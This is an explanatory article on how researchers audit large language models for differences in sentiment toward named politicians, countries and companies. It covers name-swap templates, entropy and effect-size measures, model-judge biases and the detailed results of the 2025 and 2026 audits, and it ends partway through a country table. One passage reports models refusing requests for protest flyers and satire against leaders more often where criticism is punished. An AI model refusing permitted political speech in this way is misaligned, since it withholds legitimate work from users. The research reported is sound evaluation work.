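# How large language models differ in sentiment toward named politicians, countries and industries

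## What an audit of sentiment toward named entities measures

A large language model's output about a politician, country or company can depend on the name alone. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) tests for this with sentences that have a blank for the name. In one, country X circulated "an ambitious policy roadmap", but "its funding claims collapsed when partners requested verification". The model has to label the country's action as credible or not credible. The right label is "not credible" whether X is Sweden or Algeria, because the claims failed verification. If the model is more lenient when X is Sweden, the name caused the difference, since nothing else in the input changed.

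An audit of this kind compares the sentiment of a model's output toward different entities, meaning how favourable or unfavourable it is toward named politicians, parties, governments, countries or companies. Some audits use a template, which is a sentence with a blank for the name, and replace one name with another in a name swap. In other audits, models describe political leaders, rate them, or write protest flyers against them. A difference in sentiment can therefore be a low rating for a dictator or a mislabelled sentence about Algeria, which are very different findings.

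### How a name can affect an answer

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large amount of text and learns to predict each word from the words before it. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but hasn't been trained to follow instructions. The second stage, instruction tuning, produces the models that chatbots run on. The developer trains the base model further on examples of requests and good replies, and on judgements by people or other models about which of two replies is better.

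A model can learn to treat Algeria differently from its training text, without anyone programming in an opinion of the country. If news in that text often places a country's name near reports of fraud or default, the name raises the probability of words that fit such reports. The model predicts a classification label as it would any other word, so both the name and the evidence in a sentence affect the label, and a strong association can favor a label that the evidence doesn't support. Elbouanani and colleagues (2026) call this "prior-driven hallucination". Instruction tuning can weaken such associations, but it can also add new ones, for instance through the preferences of the people who compare the replies.

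### Four ways of measuring

In classification with swapped names, the researchers fix the right answer in advance. Each prompt contains a role for the model to play, such as an international policy analyst, a short list of permitted labels, and one sentence. Elbouanani and colleagues record the probability the model gives each label, which lets them detect shifts too small to change the label itself. If a model puts 97% on "not credible" for Sweden and 99% for Algeria, its answer is the same for both, but the name has still changed the probability. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu, 2025), an earlier study from the same laboratory, swapped politicians' names in real newspaper sentences. It measured inconsistency as the entropy of the labels across names, which is zero for a model that ignores the name.

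This design gives the researcher a lot of control, provided that the sentence alone determines the correct label. The sentence about the collapsed funding claims does. Another template describes blocked aid deliveries, mass displacement and worsening conditions in areas that X governs, and the model must rate the urgency as low, moderate, high or critical. Most readers would rule out "low". But few could choose between "high" and "critical" without knowing the place, so if the name has some effect on the rating, that is hard to call a mistake. The method also tests only the choice of a label, so it could miss a model that labels sentences evenly but writes slanted paragraphs.

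Free-text description is closer to ordinary use. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, entered requests such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden", without hinting that they wanted opinions. They then pasted the reply into a new conversation with the same model and asked what its writer probably thought of Snowden, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. This method can capture tone and emphasis, which a one-word label cannot, but there is no correct score to compare the result against. Two politicians have led different lives, so their descriptions should differ, and a warmer score for one could come from the facts of that politician's life or from how the model described them.

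Swapping names can also remove that ambiguity from free text. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) wrote scenarios in which one country violates international law in a conflict with another. The scenarios are set in the future, in places with generic names such as "Eastville". They had models analyse the scenarios, then swapped the aggressor and the target. The facts and the law stay the same, so the two analyses should match in substance.

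The third approach is to ask the model for a verdict. In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2025) adapted 39 questions from opinion surveys, including whether the respondent approves of a leader's handling of the economy and whether the leader "can get things done". They asked models these questions about the leaders of 197 states, with answers on a four-point scale. The Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on content decisions at Facebook's owner, Meta, asked blunter questions in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It required a yes or no on whether a leader had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to join a protest, and whether the user should support the government.

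Verdicts are easy to compare across leaders, but they are weak evidence about tasks in which nobody requests an opinion, such as summarising an article. They can also mislead about sentiment. When models advised against protesting in countries that punish criticism of the authorities, the explanations often cited the danger to protesters and did not praise the government. A tally of favourable and unfavourable answers still counts that advice as favourable to the government. The tally also excludes models that decline to give an opinion, so the models that answer more often dominate the average.

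An audit can also count how often models refuse requests. The Oversight Board asked ten models to write flyers and limericks against leaders and institutions in ten places, and recorded the refusal rate, the share of requests that a model declined. Its reviewers also counted evasions as refusals, such as a "satirical" poem that contained no criticism. An automatic classifier then labelled all the replies and agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a test sample. The refusal rate showed unequal treatment that opinion questions missed. Models declined to give opinions equally often (41%) whether or not a country punished criticism of its leaders, but were more than twice as likely to refuse the flyers and poems where it did. A refusal rate does not measure how harsh the finished flyers were, or show whether a model refused out of deference to a ruler or caution about the user's safety. The model's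 own explanation does not settle this, because the Board warns that such explanations are an unreliable guide to what produced the output.

### Why political questionnaires measure something else

The best-known tests of political bias are questionnaires about issues. *Large Means Left* (2025), for example, drew on the Wahl-O-Mat, a German tool that matches voters to parties by their answers to policy statements.

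*The Hidden Bias* (2026) used the Political Compass Test, which places respondents on an economic and a social axis. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used the F-scale alongside the leader ratings. The F-scale is a set of 30 statements from 1950 that measures authoritarian attitudes. One of the statements is that children should above all learn obedience and respect for authority.

Such statements need not mention any politician or country. The answers indicate which policies or values a model endorses, but a model could agree with a party on most issues and still label sentences about the party's leader harshly. Buyl and colleagues also object that answers to such direct questions change with the exact wording and may poorly reflect how models behave in natural use.

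*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) measures models' positions on issues separately from their treatment of parties. Models vote for or against parliamentary motions, which shows their positions on the issues. A further test names a party as the motion's sponsor, and any change in support shows how the model treats that party.

### How large a difference is

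Audits often report the gap between two groups of entities as Cohen's d, the difference between the group averages divided by their pooled standard deviation (roughly, the typical spread of scores inside the groups):

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / pooled standard deviation

If three left-wing politicians score 0.00, 0.10 and 0.20, and three right-wing ones score −0.10, 0.00 and 0.10, the group averages are 0.10 and 0.00, the standard deviation in each group is 0.10, and Cohen's d is 1. If the scores are instead −0.40, 0.10 and 0.60 for the left and −0.50, 0.00 and 0.50 for the right, the averages are the same, but the standard deviation rises to 0.50 and d falls to 0.2. By the usual convention, a d below 0.2 is negligible and one of 0.8 or more is large.

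A very small gap in sentiment can count as a "large" effect if scores vary little. Elbouanani and colleagues (2026) calculated a bias score, which is how far a model's outputs for one entity are above or below its average for all entities in the same sentences, in standard deviations. The average score was 0.040 for politicians of the left and centre and −0.052 for those of the right and far right, a gap of 0.092. Cohen's d, which divides this gap by the pooled standard deviation of the scores, was 0.961, which implies that the pooled standard deviation was only about 0.096.

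The spread is that small because the researchers averaged each politician's scores over thousands of templates and many settings before comparing the groups. This was reasonable because, with 1.9 billion data points, almost any difference would pass a significance test if every point counted separately. But averaging also cancels out the noise a user would see in a single sentence. If the averaged scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.961 means that a randomly chosen politician of the left or centre outscores one of the right about three times in four. In any one sentence, the gap is less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so the politician of the left or centre would score higher only slightly more than half the time. The large d is evidence of a steady lean, which matters most to someone who runs a model over many documents.

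### Model judges

When there are thousands of free-text replies to score, researchers usually use a model judge, a language model that scores or compares the outputs of language models. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews evidence that judges favour replies because of the order in which they appear, their length, or because the judge wrote them itself. This last tendency is hard to measure, since a judge's own replies may really be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the judge's scores with separate "gold" judgements that stand in for true quality.

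Choosing a judge from another developer does not fully solve the problem. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judge models mark other models' answers to exam-style questions as right or wrong. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score, and the link remained after controlling for accuracy. One large Qwen model, made by Alibaba, marked a smaller Qwen model's answers as right 71% of the time and those of a Llama model from Meta 67% of the time. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model did better, by 51% to 41%.

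That experiment concerned correct answers, but the same worry applies to sentiment. A judge that has learned the same flattering associations as the model under test may score a flattering description as neutral, and the audit will then understate the difference. The name itself can also change the judge's score, so that the audit reports a difference that the text does not contain. Both risks apply to the design of Buyl and colleagues, in which the model scores its own description with the person's name visible. Elbouanani and colleagues (2025) criticised this design because it may compound biases. Their own classification test needs no judge, because it studies the model's labels themselves.

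Researchers who do need a judge can check it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used one to classify role models that the models had named, and found strong agreement when they compared its decisions with those of three other models. This suggests that random error is small, but the judges could still share a bias. Abboud and colleagues had a second model rescore every pair of replies and two people score 50 pairs independently. They also had both models rescore a subset with the country names hidden, which changed the scores only slightly. This is better evidence against a shared bias, because a judge is unlikely to favour a country it cannot identify.

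### From a measured gap to an unfair bias

Writers use "bias" for three claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that the output differs by name. Even this claim needs a baseline, because two long replies to nearly the same prompt always differ somewhat. Abboud and colleagues scored the disparity between paired replies from 0 to 15. The most uneven model, Qwen3.5-122B, averaged 4.96 for countries in conflict or tension and 2.85 for a baseline group of fictional countries and real ones without a salient recent conflict. Only the difference of 2.11 points is therefore evidence of different treatment. All seven models showed a gap in this direction, the smallest being 0.50 points.

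Saying that the difference has no basis in fact is a further claim, which ratings and descriptions alone cannot support. A model may give a low rating to a leader who jails opponents because its training text accurately describes the jailings. To rule this out, a researcher needs an outside record of what the leader did. Swapping names in a fixed sentence does not test whether an association is true either. Elbouanani and colleagues (2026) concede that their scores may partly reflect knowledge of the world and do not necessarily amount to unfairness.

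Whether a difference is unfair depends on the task. Even if Swedish governments usually keep their funding promises, the promise in the sentence about the policy roadmap has already failed, so a model that relies on Sweden's reputation makes an error. A lender assessing the risk of a loan may reasonably want a country's history of default to count, but the same lender should get the same answer for every name when checking whether a particular report describes a breach of the rules. For open-ended descriptions of public figures, there may be no agreed standard. Buyl and colleagues declined to call any model neutral or biased, and cited the political philosopher Chantal Mouffe, who rejects the ideal of neutrality and wants rival viewpoints to compete openly.

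## Swapping politicians' names in news sentences

In their 2025 audit, Elbouanani and colleagues swapped politicians' names in newspaper sentences such as "X has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict". The models' task, called target-oriented sentiment classification, was to label a sentence as positive, neutral or negative toward one entity it mentions. The researchers put each of 1,319 names into each of 450 sentences, 150 for each label. That makes 593,550 prompts for each model in each language, and nearly 25 million across seven models and six languages.

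The models were Mistral-7B, two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen (7B and 72B), two of Meta's Llama 3 (8B and 70B), Aya-Expanse-32B from the Canadian company Cohere, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The numbers give the size in billions of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. All seven date from 2024, so the results describe systems about two years old and several generations behind those that companies now sell. (The audit's own list puts most of them in 2023, but Elbouanani and colleagues (2026) date Llama 3 to April 2024 and Aya to October 2024.)

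### Choosing the names and sentences

The researchers started with everyone listed as a politician in Wikidata, the open database linked to Wikipedia. They kept those mentioned most often in CC-News, a large archive of English-language news. They took each politician's political alignment from the Wikidata entry for the politician's party. If a party had several alignments, they averaged them on a scale from −3 (far left) to 3 (far right) and rounded away from the centre, so a party listed as both left (−2) and centre-left (−1) counted as left. They put parties too broad or changeable to place on the scale in a separate "big tent" category.

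Americans made up more than a quarter of the first list, so the researchers limited the number of politicians from each country and took more from the less common political alignments. They could not balance gender; men made up 75% of the final list and 90% of some groups, such as the far right. "Politician" is used loosely here, since the list includes Adolf Hitler and Giovanni Falcone, an Italian judge who prosecuted the Mafia.

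The audit took its sentences from *MAD-TSC* (Dufraisse, Popescu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset built from European news of 2009 to 2013. Three volunteers labelled each sentence, judging it from its author's point of view as instructed. A sentence stayed in the dataset only if all three agreed, or if two agreed and the third chose a neighbouring label. Even after this filter, agreement was 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The "correct" labels are therefore good but open to dispute, which is normal for news because writers often imply criticism without stating it.

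A name swap makes a sentence false if the sentence contains a fact that fits only one person. Elbouanani and colleagues therefore rejected a sentence that called Christine Lagarde the director of the IMF and one about Angela Merkel negotiating a coalition with Germany's Social Democrats, which no foreign politician could do. They also rejected sentences that tied the politician too closely to another named person. To keep the grammar right, they wrote a male and a female version of every sentence. The French and Spanish versions came from professional translations in the dataset. For Russian, Chinese and Arabic, they used the machine translator DeepL and had native speakers check the results.

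Some odd sentences still passed. One is "At the time, he also recommended that Mussolini and Hitler develop closer ties", which describes something impossible when Jacinda Ardern, New Zealand's former prime minister, replaces Mussolini. Another is about the damage to the EU's reputation from José Manuel Barroso's decision to meet the Uzbek dictator Islam Karimov, which makes little sense if a Brazilian politician replaces Barroso. In such cases, a label could change because the name fits the sentence badly, not because the model associates the politician with anything good or bad.

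The prompt is a more serious problem because its examples contained real names. The researchers gave the models nine labelled examples before each sentence, which improved accuracy, especially in Arabic. One of the three negative examples was about Marine Le Pen, the French far-right leader, and reported only that two candidates would court the voters who had backed her ideas. The other two negative examples were about Merkel. A model could learn from the Le Pen example that a far-right name is enough for a negative label, and Le Pen was also one of the politicians tested. This probably does not explain the whole pattern, since the team's later audit found a similar political lean with anonymous examples and with no examples.

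### The inconsistency measure

To measure how much the name matters, the researchers collect the labels that one sentence receives across all 1,319 names and calculate their entropy, a measure of how evenly the labels are spread. If p is the share of names that yield a given label, then

H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over the three labels. Inconsistency is the average of H over all m sentences:

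IC = (1/m) Σ H(Yᵢ)

where Yᵢ is the set of labels for sentence i.

Suppose a sentence is labelled "positive" for 70% of names, "neutral" for 20% and "negative" for 10%. With base-2 logarithms, its entropy is 0.360 + 0.464 + 0.332, or about 1.16 bits. The maximum is 1.58 bits, when each label gets a third of the names. If a second sentence is labelled "negative" for every name, its entropy is 0, and the inconsistency is the average of the two, 0.58. Elbouanani and colleagues do not state the base of their logarithm. With natural logarithms, the first sentence would score 0.80 instead of 1.16. This makes their values hard to compare with those from other studies, but does not affect comparisons within the audit.

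Entropy does not depend on which names get which label. A model that gives "negative" to 30% of politicians at random has the same inconsistency as one that gives it to the 30% furthest to the right. Entropy also does not depend on how far apart the labels are. A 70–30 split between positive and neutral scores the same as one between positive and negative. A model that calls every sentence neutral scores zero, which counts as fully consistent. The researchers therefore plotted inconsistency against accuracy, and used average sentiment scores to see which politicians gained or lost.

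### Which politicians gained and lost

All 42 combinations of model and language showed some inconsistency. On average, the models gave more favourable labels to politicians of the left, centre-left and centre than to those of the right and far right. Each politician's score runs from −1, if every label is negative, to 1, if every label is positive. A model that labelled all 450 sentences correctly would give every politician a score of 0. Le Pen scored −0.28 and Donald Trump −0.23, which is equivalent to moving 23 labels in every 100 one step down, for example from neutral to negative.

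Scores were even lower for Joseph Stalin (−0.34), Nick Griffin, a former leader of the British National Party (−0.36), Heinrich Himmler (−0.55) and Hitler (−0.81). The highest scores were much closer to zero, at 0.14 for Falcone, 0.13 for John F. Kennedy, and 0.12 for both Ardern and the American civil rights activist Fannie Lou Hamer. The names of notorious people, including a communist dictator, therefore lowered sentiment much more than the names of admired people raised it.

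Hitler's and Himmler's scores alone could pull down a far-right average. The audit tested significance with the Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of politicians in two groups, so one extreme score has little influence. The table below counts the model–language pairs in which the left ranked significantly above another group, at the audit's threshold of p < 0.01. It excludes GPT-4o-mini in English and Chinese, because the published figures for the two languages are identical and one set is presumably a copying error. It also excludes Llama 3-8B in Arabic, for which the published tables have no figures.

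| Left-wing politicians ranked above | English, French and Spanish (20 pairs) | Russian, Chinese and Arabic (19 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Far right | 20 | 16 |
| Right | 20 | 15 |
| Centre-right | 17 | 7 |
| Far left | 14 | 7 |

The bias against far-right politicians is the most consistent result. The only exceptions in the table are Mistral-7B in Chinese and Arabic and Qwen-7B in Arabic, though according to the paper, Llama 3-8B in Arabic also showed no significant bias against the far right. The gap between left and centre-right politicians is much less consistent outside the three Western languages.

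The far left also often ranked below the left, so sentiment did not fall steadily from left to right. Describing the results simply as "left-wing bias" omits this pattern and the differences between models and languages. Mistral-7B ranked far-left politicians below centre-right ones in English, French, Spanish and Russian, while GPT-4o-mini ranked them above centre-right ones in French, Spanish and Russian. In Arabic, GPT-4o-mini ranked the far right above the right.

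The researchers also placed politicians on a map with an economic axis and a social axis, using party scores from ParlGov, a database of parties in democracies. They divided the map into 100 squares, calculated the average sentiment in each, then smoothed the results by averaging neighbouring squares. Politicians from left-libertarian parties, which are economically left-wing and socially liberal, got more favourable labels than those from right-authoritarian parties. Centrists also got favourable labels. This pattern comes entirely from how the models labelled other people's sentences, but it matches the left-libertarian position where questionnaires have often placed chatbots.

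Politicians with similar views also tended to get similar labels, sentence by sentence. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity was 0.92 between Pedro Sánchez and Olaf Scholz, the Spanish and German social democrats, and 0.89 between Jean-Luc Mélenchon and Jeremy Corbyn, of the French and British left. Elbouanani and colleagues take this as evidence that models have an internal representation of politicians. But the test uses the same sentences for every name, so any two names should get similar labels, and a value of 0.92 means little by itself. The politicians also separated into two blocks, one associated with liberal democracies and the other with authoritarian tendencies, which is stronger evidence.

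### Language and model size

Political differences were larger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Chinese and Arabic. One possible reason is that some models are worse at Arabic, and random mistakes dilute any effect of the name. In a preliminary test with the original names, Mistral-7B had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.69 in English but 0.53 in Arabic. This can't be the full explanation, because Llama 3-8B did slightly better in Arabic (0.63) than in English (0.59), but its penalty for the far right was clear in English and not significant in Arabic.

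Aya helps to separate the effect of the prompt's language from that of the training text's source. Cohere built it for many languages and relied heavily on text translated from English and other widely used languages. Aya also clearly preferred the left to the far right in Arabic, Russian and Chinese, and its labels varied less between languages than those of the Qwen models. This would be expected if associations from English text survive translation. But Aya is only one model, and the much larger Qwen-72B, which was trained differently, also ranked the left well above the far right in Arabic.

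Within the Qwen and Llama families, the larger model had the stronger political lean. Qwen-72B also gave more similar labels across languages than Qwen-7B. The researchers suggest that larger models absorb more of the implicit patterns in their training text. This assumes that both sizes in a family were trained on similar text, which the companies have not published. A larger model may also have learned more about minor politicians, so that their names carry more information. Larger models are usually better classifiers too, so they make fewer random errors that could mask a lean. The audit can't distinguish between these explanations, but under any of them, choosing a more accurate model does not remove the effect of the name.

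### Replacing real names with invented ones

The researchers had GPT-4 invent a name for each politician, matched by gender, birth year and country, and repeated the audit with these names as both a control and a remedy. Differences between political groups mostly disappeared. Scores for the invented names ranged from −0.057 for János Sárközi, the least favoured, to 0.036 for Talita Ribeiro, the most favoured. That range of about 0.09 is less than a quarter of the gap between Ardern and Le Pen.

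Inconsistency fell less. *Analyzing and reducing political bias in large language models*, from the researchers' institute, CEA-List, reports that bias fell by half but does not name the measure. If the figure refers to inconsistency, the two results are compatible, because label changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average over 450 sentences but all count toward entropy. Much of the remaining bias would then be erratic sensitivity to names rather than a steady preference for anyone. Accuracy rose slightly in most cases, so the models did not need the real names to do the task.

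Part of the remaining difference was systematic. Female names averaged 0.03 and male names −0.01, and most of the ten highest-scoring names were female. Russian and other non-Western names scored lower. Of the ten lowest-scoring names, three had the first name Vladimir and two had the first name Boris.

Some of the invented names also match or resemble those of real public figures. Boris Gromov, in the bottom ten, is the name of the general who led the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan. Reginald Tyndall shares a surname with the founder of the British National Party, and Sárközi is close to Sarkozy. These may be coincidences, but Elbouanani and colleagues themselves recommend checking that replacement names are not politically charged.

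Anyone who uses a model to measure the tone of news could remedy this by replacing politicians' names first, which requires no change to the model. It would probably work less well on ordinary articles than in the audit, where the researchers had already removed sentences that identified the politician in other ways. For example, an article that calls someone the US president still identifies that person after the name is replaced.

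### Fame, nationality and press coverage

The control with invented names shows that something the models associate with the real politicians contributes to the bias, but not that this is ideology. An invented name removes the politician's party, but also their fame, crimes, achievements and press coverage. Elbouanani and colleagues conclude that political attributes are the main source of the bias, which is more than the experiment supports.

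The comparison with invented names makes gender and nationality unlikely as the main causes, because the invented names preserve both. The share of men was about 15 percentage points higher on the far right than in the whole list, and with invented names the gap between women and men was 0.04. Gender would therefore lower the far-right average by only about 0.006 (0.15 × 0.04). Nationality had some effect, as the results for the name Vladimir suggest, and sampling from many countries limited it further. Neither the invented names nor the sampling removes what a model associates with a real politician's government. A name linked to a dictatorship may get a negative label for that reason, whatever the politician's ideology.

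The researchers controlled less for fame. They chose frequently mentioned politicians from every group but did not report results for politicians with equal numbers of mentions. Fame does not obviously raise or lower a score, since Kennedy and Hitler are both famous and their scores are at opposite ends. But it could widen a gap between groups. If the far-right politicians on the list were better known than the centrists, the models would have stronger associations, good or bad, with the far-right politicians' names.

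The tone of press coverage is the strongest alternative explanation, and the audit did not control for it. Some of the audit's researchers had already measured it in France. *Combining Objective and Subjective Perspectives for Political News Understanding* (Dufraisse, Popescu and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 457,000 French news articles from 2016 to 2022 and scored the sentiment toward each politician mentioned. Trump averaged −0.430 and Le Pen −0.265, against −0.052 for Mélenchon and −0.035 for Joe Biden. The radical right got more negative coverage than other groups, and women got more favourable coverage than men. The models in the audit showed both patterns. How often the press mentioned a political group had almost no correlation with the sentiment toward it (0.06).

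The match is weaker elsewhere on the political spectrum. Major French outlets treated the centre-left, centre and centre-right about equally, but most models in the audit ranked the left above the centre-right, at least in Western languages. The French press was also relatively favourable to the radical left, which many of the models ranked below the left. These mismatches do not rule out press tone as a cause, because one country's coverage represents the training text of seven models poorly.

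The French figures may also contain some of the bias they are meant to explain. Dufraisse and colleagues scored the articles with a smaller language model trained on *MAD-TSC*, the same dataset that supplied the audit's sentences. The model was about as accurate for politicians absent from its training data as for those present, but they did not swap names to see whether its labels changed. If it penalised far-right names, coverage of far-right politicians would look harsher than it was. A better test would have people score the coverage with the names hidden, then compare left-wing and right-wing politicians who had received equally harsh coverage. If the audited models still gave the right-wing politicians worse labels, press tone could not fully explain the difference.

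## The largest name-swapping audit: politicians and countries

The 2025 audit covered a single task and could only use newspaper sentences that would fit any politician's name. In January 2026, Elbouanani and colleagues released a far larger audit that used sentences written by a language model. It covers 984 politicians, 228 countries and territories, and 1,200 companies, and tests each kind of entity on four tasks, with about 1,000 templates per task. Among the companies, retailers scored well, while defence and pharmaceutical firms scored badly.

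The audit puts every name into every template written for that kind of name. It runs each resulting sentence through 16 models in three languages (English, Russian and Chinese) and four prompt formats, which gives 192 answers per sentence and about 1.9 billion in total. Each answer is a single token (a word or piece of a word), so the audit took only about 1,600 hours of computing on Nvidia's A100 chips.

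Most of the 16 models come from two families. Nine are versions of Alibaba's Qwen and five are versions of Meta's Llama. The other two are Mistral-7B and Aya-32B. All came out between December 2023 and April 2025, and anyone can download them. Four are base models, each with an instruction-tuned counterpart in the audit.

### Writing sentences with a known answer

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote the templates. For each one, the researchers drew five keywords at random, some general ("however", "report") and some specific to the task ("treaty", "ratification"), and chose a label for the sentence to imply. GPT-5.1 had to convey the label without stating it, call the entity only "X", avoid real places and events, and write like a journalist. Given the label "not credible" and keywords including "taskforce", "chance" and "analysis", it wrote a sentence in which X "hastily assembled a taskforce" with little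 chance of achieving anything before its mandate expired.

The researchers asked for equal numbers of templates for each label, and every country appears in all of them, so a country's name gives no information about the right label. North Korea, for example, acts credibly in exactly as many sentences as Norway does. If the name influences a model's labels, it can therefore only reduce accuracy, provided that the rest of the sentence determines the right label.

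The sentences indicate the correct label more clearly in some tasks than in others. The correct label is the one the researchers requested from GPT-5.1, and the tested models' agreement with it varied widely by task. The table gives their average accuracy as an F1 score.

| Task | Labels, from most to least favourable | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries: credibility | credible, not credible | 0.868 |
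| Countries: sentiment | positive, neutral, negative | 0.744 |
| Countries: international law | ordinary breach, serious violation | 0.727 |
| Countries: humanitarian urgency | low, moderate, high, critical | 0.451 |
| Politicians: policy intent | public good, populism, lobbying | 0.837 |
| Politicians: sentiment | positive, neutral, negative | 0.766 |
| Politicians: misconduct | minor lapse, conflict of interest, requires investigation | 0.552 |
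| Politicians: leadership | excellent, good, bad, catastrophic | 0.471 |

Four labels are harder to get right than two, which explains some of the low scores, but neighbouring labels such as "high" and "critical" also overlap. It is much safer to say that the text alone determines the answer for credibility than for urgency or leadership.

### Comparing synthetic and real sentences

Synthetic sentences might provoke biases that real text does not. To check, Elbouanani and colleagues took four existing datasets: *MAD-TSC*, European news sentences used once for politicians and once for parties; P-Stance, which records stances toward politicians; FinEntity, financial texts about companies; and LIAR, a fake-news dataset in which they varied the news source. They replaced the entity in each sentence with a blank and had GPT-5.1 rewrite sentences that revealed details such as gender or place. They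 then generated a synthetic dataset for each task, scored every entity on both the real and synthetic data, and calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores.

The names that a model favours in real sentences are mostly the names it favours in synthetic ones. Across seven models and three languages, the correlations between the two ranged from 0.57 (Aya on LIAR in English) to 0.98 (the base version of Llama-3-70B on *MAD-TSC* in Chinese), where 1 is a perfect match. More than four in five were at least 0.80.

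None of the four datasets is about countries, however, so the country results have no direct check of this kind. The datasets also don't involve judging leadership, misconduct, credibility or urgency. GPT-5.1 edited some of the real sentences, which may have made them more like its own. Finally, a correlation compares only the pattern of scores, so it would still be perfect if synthetic text doubled every bias.

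### How the bias score works

The calculation starts with the probability that the model gives each label. Every label has a weight, with higher weights for more favourable labels. In the credibility task, "credible" has a weight of 2 and "not credible" a weight of 1. The raw score s of a name in a template is the expected weight:

s = Σ (weight of label × probability of label)

If a model assigns a 97% probability to "not credible" for Sweden, Sweden's raw score is 0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 2 = 1.03. If it assigns 99% for Algeria, that country's raw score is 1.01.

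Some templates describe failures and others successes, so raw scores from different templates are not comparable. The next step standardises them within each template. From each raw score, the researchers subtract μ, the average for all entities in that template, and divide the result by σ, the standard deviation of those scores:

δ = (s − μ) / σ

Suppose there are only three countries, and a model gives "credible" a probability of 0.9 for one, 0.6 for another and 0.3 for the third. The average is 0.6, and the deviations from it are 0.3, 0 and −0.3. The standard deviation is √((0.09 + 0 + 0.09) / 3), or about 0.245, so the standardised scores are +1.22, 0 and −1.22. The audit's weights would turn the probabilities into 1.9, 1.6 and 1.3, but the scores would be the same because subtracting the average removes the extra 1.

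An entity's score for a task is its average δ over all the templates in that task, and its overall score is the average of its four task scores.

Each score is relative to the average for its list, so a model that rated all 228 countries as equally untrustworthy would still produce a score of 0 for each. A positive score for Sweden could mean that the model overrates Sweden's trustworthiness, or that it rates Sweden correctly and most other countries too low. Country scores can't be compared with politician scores, because each list has its own average.

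Dividing by the standard deviation also discards the effect size. If the three probabilities were 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48, the standardised scores would again be +1.22, 0 and −1.22, although hardly any user would notice the difference. How extreme the scores are after averaging depends on whether the countries keep the same order from one template to the next. If a second template gave 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, reversing the first example, all three countries would average 0 despite a gap of 60 percentage points in both templates. The formula therefore gives a model with tiny, steady preferences more extreme scores than one with large, erratic ones. The inconsistency measure from the 2025 audit has the opposite weakness, because it detects erratic labels but not who benefits.

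### Politicians

The main political result is the small but steady gap described earlier between politicians of the left, centre-left and centre, who averaged +0.040, and those of the right and far right, who averaged −0.052 (d = 0.961). The comparison leaves out the far left and the centre-right, who make up a quarter of the list. The scores average zero across the whole list, so those two groups together must have averaged about −0.02. The models therefore favoured politicians from the left to the centre, rather than the left as a whole.

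The five highest and five lowest scores belong to well-known people:

| Politician | Country | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Jacinda Ardern | New Zealand | +0.55 |
| Alexei Navalny | Russia | +0.50 |
| Joe Biden | United States | +0.37 |
| Caroline Lucas | United Kingdom | +0.32 |
| Jeremy Corbyn | United Kingdom | +0.31 |
| Viktor Yanukovych | Ukraine | −0.45 |
| Vladimir Zhirinovsky | Russia | −0.45 |
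| Marine Le Pen | France | −0.52 |
| Silvio Berlusconi | Italy | −0.63 |
| Donald Trump | United States | −0.87 |

These cases are exceptional, because the typical spread within the political groups was only about 0.1 and most politicians scored close to their group's average. Ideology also doesn't fully explain the extremes. Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024, had a nationalist past and was not a typical left-winger. Courts convicted Berlusconi of tax fraud and Yanukovych, Ukraine's former president, of treason, which could easily count against them in a task about misconduct.

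Women averaged +0.075 and men −0.019, a gap (d = 0.989) about as large as the one between the political camps. The men's average is near zero mainly because men make up 80% of the list and so largely determine the overall average. Gender and politics overlap, since women are 23% of the politicians from left to centre but 13% of those on the right and far right. Multiplying that difference by the gender gap of 0.094 gives about 0.01, so gender can account for roughly a ninth of the political gap.

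The far right did worst when models judged the intent behind a policy, averaging −0.131 against +0.017 for everyone else (d = 0.725). Models leaned toward "populism" and "lobbying" for far-right names. "Populism" has a lower weight than "public good", but it is also a standard term among political scientists for many far-right parties, so part of this penalty may come from models applying a familiar description. It is still an error if the sentence describes a policy for the public good.

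The order reversed in the leadership task, where far-right politicians averaged +0.017 and the others −0.003, a small effect (d = 0.329). A model can evidently associate a politician with both bad motives and strong leadership, so an audit with only one of these tasks would have been misleading. The leadership task also showed the widest gender gap, and its ten highest-scoring politicians were all women. Elbouanani and colleagues nevertheless state that the ideological divide persists in every task. For leadership, that can be true only if low scores for the mainstream right outweighed the far right's advantage.

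The researchers also compared the full list of scores each politician received across templates and mapped similar politicians close together. The map did not separate left from right, which further weakens the ideological reading. It did show national clusters, such as groups of Japanese and of Ukrainian politicians from several parties. The most similar pairs often had little in common except a first name. Rafael Palacios and Rafael Aguilar had a similarity of 0.975, where 1 means identical, and Claire Hanna and Clare Daly had a similarity of 0.978 in Russian. For obscure politicians, the models seem to respond to the sound or origin of a name. Trump's scores resembled those of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's left-wing authoritarian leader, which suggests that reputation can matter more than ideology for famous politicians.

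### Countries

The differences between countries were much larger. Western industrialised countries averaged +0.277 and those of the Global South −0.053. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 1.939 means that a randomly chosen Western country would outscore one from the Global South about nine times in ten. The Global South's average is close to zero because most countries belong to that group and pull the overall average toward their own.

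The five highest and five lowest scores were:

| Country or territory | Score |
|---|---|
| Sweden | +0.62 |
| Denmark | +0.60 |
| Norway | +0.58 |
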